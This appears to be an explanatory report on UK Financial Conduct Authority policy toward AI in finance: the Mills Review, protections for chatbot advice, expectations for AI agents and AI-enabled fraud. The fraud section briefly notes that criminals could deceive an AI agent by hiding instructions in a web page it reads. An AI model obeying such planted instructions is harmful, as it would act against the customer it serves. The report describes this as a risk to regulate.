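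Firms can easily miss problems in each of the three areas. A bank's chatbot may satisfy most customers but confuse those with dementia, and the bank will miss this in the average satisfaction score unless it looks at vulnerable customers separately. A lender may buy a credit model for which the head of lending and the technology chief each think the other is responsible. An insurer may rely on one provider's model to sort its claims and discover during an outage that none of its remaining staff can sort them by hand.

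Reactions to the paper were mixed. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone took it as a reminder that AI is "not a regulatory free pass", in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, and argued that insurers need different controls for different uses. David Rundle, a partner at BCLP, complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shine "little light on regulatory expectations". Both can be right, since firms can infer from a list of failings that the FCA is watching, but not how much control is enough.

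Lawyers are treating the examples almost as a standard. Latham & Watkins advised firms to compare each of their AI uses with the good and poor practices, and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. Lawyers also told Law360 that they expected tougher supervision and enforcement. If they are right, the difference between examples and rules will matter less than the FCA suggests. The FCA normally has to consult and publish a cost-benefit analysis before it makes a rule, but it can publish examples of practice without doing either. Firms could therefore face some of the costs of new rules with less say over what the rules require.

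The FCA also needs to hear about AI failures to keep its examples current. Its general principles already require firms to disclose anything about themselves that it would reasonably expect to know, which should include a serious AI failure. It is less clear whether they must report near misses. If an employee stops a trading agent before it places an order 100 times too large, the firm has lost nothing and may see no reason to tell anyone. Yet ten such reports about the same model would be a useful warning to other firms using it. Reporting also depends on monitoring, and only about half of firms said they monitor continuously.

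The paper met the Committee's deadline with more than two months to spare and addresses both consumer protection and accountability, as the Committee asked. In November, the FCA added a page on its expectations for agentic AI. The guidance is practical, but it is hard to call it comprehensive when a specialist lawyer cannot find the FCA's expectations in it. Firms probably most need a fuller answer on the accountability of senior managers. An executive who signs off a bought-in model needs to know what checks would count as reasonable, and most firms admit that they don't know such models well. Examples of good practice also do little to address the MPs' concern about a major incident, because a firm that follows them all could still be affected when a model it shares with its competitors fails.

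## AI in consumer protection and financial crime

The FCA's strategy has little on AI in its chapters on consumers and financial crime. The Mills Review filled much of this gap in July 2026 by describing how AI could help consumers and the criminals who target them.

### How Mills reached his findings

The FCA Board asked Mills to examine how AI could transform retail finance by 2030 and beyond. According to Insurance Business' *FCA launches forward-looking review as 'agentic AI' reshapes financial services*, he invited comments on four themes: how AI might evolve, how it might affect markets and firms, how it might affect consumers, and how regulators might need to adapt. He received 140 written submissions. The FCA also ran eight focus groups in London and Leeds, which helped shape Yonder Consulting's survey of 5,026 UK adults.

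Mills applied the five human roles, from operator to observer, to consumers as well as to the FCA's supervisors. For example, a consumer with £10,000 in a savings account acts as an operator when she asks the AI to explain the account's terms. As a collaborator, she works with it to compare accounts. As a consultant, she tells it her preferences and decides whether to follow the switching plan it recommends. As an approver, she authorises a transfer the AI has prepared. As an observer, she sets limits, lets the AI move the money whenever it finds a better rate, and checks a log afterwards.

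Mistakes become harder to catch as the user moves from operator to observer. An operator can check a wrong answer before acting on it, while an observer may learn of the error only after the AI has locked her savings away for five years. Mills argued that the main questions therefore shift from accuracy to consent, accountability and redress.

Mills found the regulatory framework sound, but *The Mills Review*, by the law firm CMS, highlights his warning that the framework may come under increasing strain as AI becomes more autonomous. Under the Consumer Duty, for example, firms should help customers understand what they are buying. That is harder to show when a customer's AI agent chose the product and the customer never read about it.

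No firm that responded to the review argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime. But firms' satisfaction with their rules is weak evidence that the rules protect consumers. Mills also acknowledged in his foreword that he helped build the Consumer Duty, so he was not a neutral judge of it.

### What consumers want and what they could gain

One in five adults told Yonder they would probably or definitely use AI that acts on its own within preset goals. International Adviser reported that this is equivalent to 11 million people. The share rose to 30% for AI that asks permission before each action and 36% for AI that only makes recommendations. These answers concern hypothetical products, and people's current behaviour is more cautious. Among people who had recently dealt with their finances, 16% used AI for financial services, mostly to get information or suggestions.

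About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice. Financial Institutions News (2026) described this as the share who use the tools for advice, which overstates how common the practice is. Of the people who use AI, 75% trust it to explain things clearly but only 23% trust it to avoid misleading them.

Many people do not know how they are protected. Only 40% of those surveyed correctly said there was no formal route to redress if a general-purpose AI tool gave them investment advice, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In a separate FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated. About 80% of the less experienced investors had already used AI to help them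 invest. This group is the most likely to act on a chatbot's answer, though it is not typical of the population.

Mills hoped AI could fix problems that regulation has failed to solve for years. Only 9% of consumers use traditional financial advice, and 30% have life or income protection insurance. Few people switch products even when they could get a better deal, and £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If AI agents moved all of that money to accounts paying one percentage point more, savers would earn an extra £3 billion a year. The real gain would probably be smaller, because banks that could no longer rely on customers' inertia might cut their best rates.

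An agent could also steer people towards whichever products pay its owner most. Mills warned that whoever controls the AI through which people shop for financial products could decide which ones they see. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Greg Davies of the wealth technology company Oxford Risk doubted that "a plausible-sounding chatbot" would close the advice gap without really understanding the client. Debt advisers gave Mills some evidence for this concern. They had seen clients arrive with incorrect information from general-purpose AI, and had to guide them back to safer options.

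The benefits may also not reach the people who need them most. In the survey, 45% of respondents saw no benefit in using AI for everyday money management, and 24% said nothing would encourage them to use it. These respondents were generally older and had lower incomes.

### One pension question, two kinds of protection

Suppose a 45-year-old asks a general-purpose chatbot whether she should leave her employer's pension scheme. The chatbot compares the charges and recommends a cheaper personal pension, but it doesn't account for the £2,000 a year her employer contributes, which would stop if she left. She follows the recommendation and notices the loss three years later, after missing £6,000 in contributions, not counting any investment growth.

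Suppose instead that she had received the same bad recommendation from an AI adviser run by an authorised firm. Her protection would be very different. EconoTimes reported that the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but that tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it.

| | General-purpose chatbot | Authorised firm's AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
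| Standard of advice | No FCA standard | Advice must suit her circumstances, and the Consumer Duty applies |
| Responsibility to the FCA | None for the answer | The firm is responsible, and a senior manager may be too |
| Complaints | No access to the Financial Ombudsman Service | The firm first, then the ombudsman, free of charge |
| If the company fails | No cover from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme | The scheme may compensate her, up to a limit |

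The chatbot's user still has rights under general consumer and data protection law. But she might have to go to court to recover her money, and the provider could point to terms telling her not to rely on the chatbot's answers. She could complain about the authorised company that sold her the new pension if it had misled her, but not about the chatbot's recommendation.

Using the authorised firm gives her a practical way to make someone put a mistake right. The firm's AI is not necessarily more accurate than the chatbot, and could run on the same model. The ombudsman also would not compensate her simply because a suitable investment had performed badly.

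### The seven recommendations and the FCA's response

Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the financial system.
3. Monitor the move to more autonomous AI and adapt the regulatory frameworks.
4. Expand the AI Lab.
5. Enable the foundations for agentic finance, which the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarised as work on trust, permissions, authentication, data access and consumer control.
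6. Build the Agentic Supervisory Model.
7. Develop a trusted public-interest AI service to improve people's financial capability.

On 19 October, Rusu said the FCA was incorporating six of the seven into its current work. Curvestone AI, a company that sells compliance software, reported in *What is the FCA Mills Review?* that the exception was the public-interest service, and that the FCA would build on existing projects instead. One is a TechSprint run by the international body for securities regulators, where teams develop prototypes to help investors spot scams and challenge unreliable AI output.

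A regulator has sensible reasons not to build its own money assistant, including the risk of having to answer for the assistant's mistakes. But the recommendation to build it was the most directly aimed at people who cannot afford good commercial AI or do not trust it. A scam-spotting tool for investors does little for someone with debts and no savings.

Mills wanted the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months of publication, by 6 January 2027 at the latest. The law firm Stephenson Harwood said the review would determine whether the law, the perimeter or the guidance needs to change. The FCA has already indicated that it would prefer to clarify the existing boundary rather than simply expand its remit, according to Curvestone. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, also ruled out advocating new legislation, as reported in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands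 firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026).

For now the FCA is relying on disclaimers. Grice (2026) reports in *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* that Rusu called on AI providers to explain the limits of their models' financial information and advice through "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers". Better disclaimers might help the many people who wrongly think they are protected, but would not give them any protection. The FCA also has little power to require disclaimers from companies it considers outside its remit, and it set no deadline.

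Rusu made two further commitments that could matter more. The FCA will work with industry, other regulators and leading AI developers on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability, again without a deadline. She also said firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses.

### What the FCA expects of AI agents

The FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) online on 24 November for authorised firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

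Authorised firms remain responsible for an AI system even if another company supplies it. They have to understand how much autonomy it has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in normal conditions and under stress. They should also prepare for customers who use their own AI agents. For example, an agent might instruct a bank to pay £900 for flights when the customer had set a limit of £500. The bank needs a way to recognise the agent, check its authority and help the customer if the payment goes through.

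The FCA asked firms to consider whether they should accept payments from AI agents and what liabilities they would take on if they did. The question is reasonable, but firms could have raised it without the FCA. Refusing all such payments will block useful services, but a bank that accepts them cannot be sure who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions.

**Technology providers** have to work out whether their AI agents do anything that requires authorisation. Stan (2026) reported in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that companies are not exempt just because they call themselves technology providers. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all need permission. The FCA said it would use its powers against companies that offer regulated services without authorisation.

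Whether a product falls inside the regulatory perimeter can change as it develops. An app that only displays account balances might move inside the perimeter by adding a button to apply for a loan. The FCA acknowledged that personalisation makes the boundary harder to find. A chatbot that stores a user's salary, debts and age can answer a general question about pensions with something very like a personal recommendation.

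Social media platforms that launch agents face the same test. Financial promotions (invitations to buy financial products) may also require authorisation. A platform's shopping assistant that offers a user credit for a sofa could therefore raise questions about both promotions and credit broking.

According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA also published guidance for consumers, who can ask an agent to seek approval for each transaction or let it act within preset limits. The FCA encourages them to check what protection they have if something goes wrong and to consider what data they share. Further examples of good and poor practice, reported on 30 November in O'Hanlon's *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (2026), also focused on clear limits for agents.

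A firm limit, such as £100 a week, may protect people better than constant requests for approval, which they can soon accept without reading. The FCA plans an Agentic Policy Sprint to discuss such issues with companies and policymakers, but has not set a date.

### Should the FCA regulate AI providers?

Gareth Fatchett, a solicitor, thinks some providers may already be giving regulated advice. *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (Fatchett, 2026) challenges the FCA's position that people who use general-purpose models are not receiving regulated advice, and describes asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. The argument has force because, in the pension example, the saver receives the same recommendation from both tools and loses the same £6,000, but has access to the ombudsman in only one case.

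Authorised firms have a commercial reason to agree. The law firm TLT warned of an uneven playing field if regulated firms have obligations that AI platforms influencing the same decisions do not. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed the idea of reconsidering the perimeter for this reason. Its members would benefit if their new competitors had to meet the same costs, but the concern may still be valid.

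ShareSoc, a society for individual shareholders, noted in its piece *The Mills Review* that Mills had reached a "relatively reassuring conclusion" despite recognising that AI could reduce people's control over their finances. In *The FCA has finally woken up to the AI revolution*, Omar Salem (2026) saw the review differently, as a significant move away from a hands-off approach.

UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued that premature rules or guidance on agentic AI could slow down useful products. It wanted any intervention to address specific uncertainties, with advice from industry. Widening the regulatory perimeter could also harm consumers. If providers needed authorisation for every answer about money, many might make their chatbots refuse such questions, and people who cannot afford an adviser would lose a source of help that is often good enough.

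This argument is strong against regulating all financial information from chatbots, but weaker against regulating personal recommendations, which can do more harm. The FCA cannot decide the question alone because Parliament sets the regulatory perimeter. It can tell ministers where the perimeter no longer protects people, but its decision not to advocate legislation makes an early change less likely.

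### How AI changes fraud

AI gives criminals more convincing ways to deceive. Deepfakes are fabricated videos, images or recordings that can imitate a relative or a bank employee. Synthetic identities are invented people, often combining real and false details, that criminals use to open accounts. Mills also warned of personalised social engineering, in which fraudsters use what they know about a victim to win their trust.

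The cost of writing a scam message may matter as much as how realistic it is. Suppose a message persuades one person in 10,000 to send £2,000, so that each message earns 20p on average. The scam loses money if each personalised message takes £1 worth of someone's time to write, but if AI can write one for a penny, the scam is very profitable and the criminal has a strong incentive to send millions.

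Agents create another weakness because a criminal may be able to deceive one without speaking to its owner, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. Since October 2024, rules have required payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud. It is not obvious how those rules would apply if the criminal deceived only the agent.

People reported losing £1.2 billion to investment fraud in 2025. Not all of these losses involved AI, since criminals can run a fake investment website without it.

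The FCA's Advanced Analytics Unit uses automation to search the web and monitor social media for possible scams, then ranks them by priority, according to A-Team Insight. Finding scam websites quickly matters because they can take money from more people the longer they stay up. In 2024 the FCA also brought firms and technologists together to test whether AI could detect manipulative trading across several markets.

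Network analytics can also help, for instance by linking a new investment company's phone number to a known scam website. Similarly, firms can check a payment against the customer's past behaviour and reports about the recipient. But they will have to adapt their controls to AI agents, since 20 payments in a minute at 3 a.m. may look like fraud even when a legitimate agent makes them.

The annual work programmes commit the FCA to detecting financial crime with data, but neither promises a reduction in AI-enabled fraud.

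### What the FCA cannot do alone

Most authorised push payment fraud starts online or through telecoms, so preventing it depends heavily on Ofcom, the communications regulator. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to tackle illegal content, including fraud. The FCA can warn the public about a fake investment advert and ask a platform to remove it, but Ofcom is mainly responsible for making the platform improve its general defences. Charltons Quantum reported that Rathi has called for financial firms, technology providers, telecoms companies and public authorities to work together on fraud.

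The reimbursement rules put the cost of authorised push payment fraud on payment firms, even when the victim met the criminal on social media. This gives banks a strong financial incentive to improve their AI defences, while a platform may have earned money from selling the criminal an advert.

The critical third parties regime addresses another risk, the failure of a supplier that many firms share. If a large cloud provider failed, for example, several banks could lose their fraud checks at once and have to choose between stopping payments and letting them through unchecked. Rathi told firms to expect more scrutiny of these dependencies under the regime.

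The regime is about resilience, so it would not improve a chatbot's pension advice or give its users access to the ombudsman. Even if the Treasury designated a leading AI developer, as it has designated the large cloud providers, who compensates a consumer for bad advice would still depend on the regulatory perimeter.
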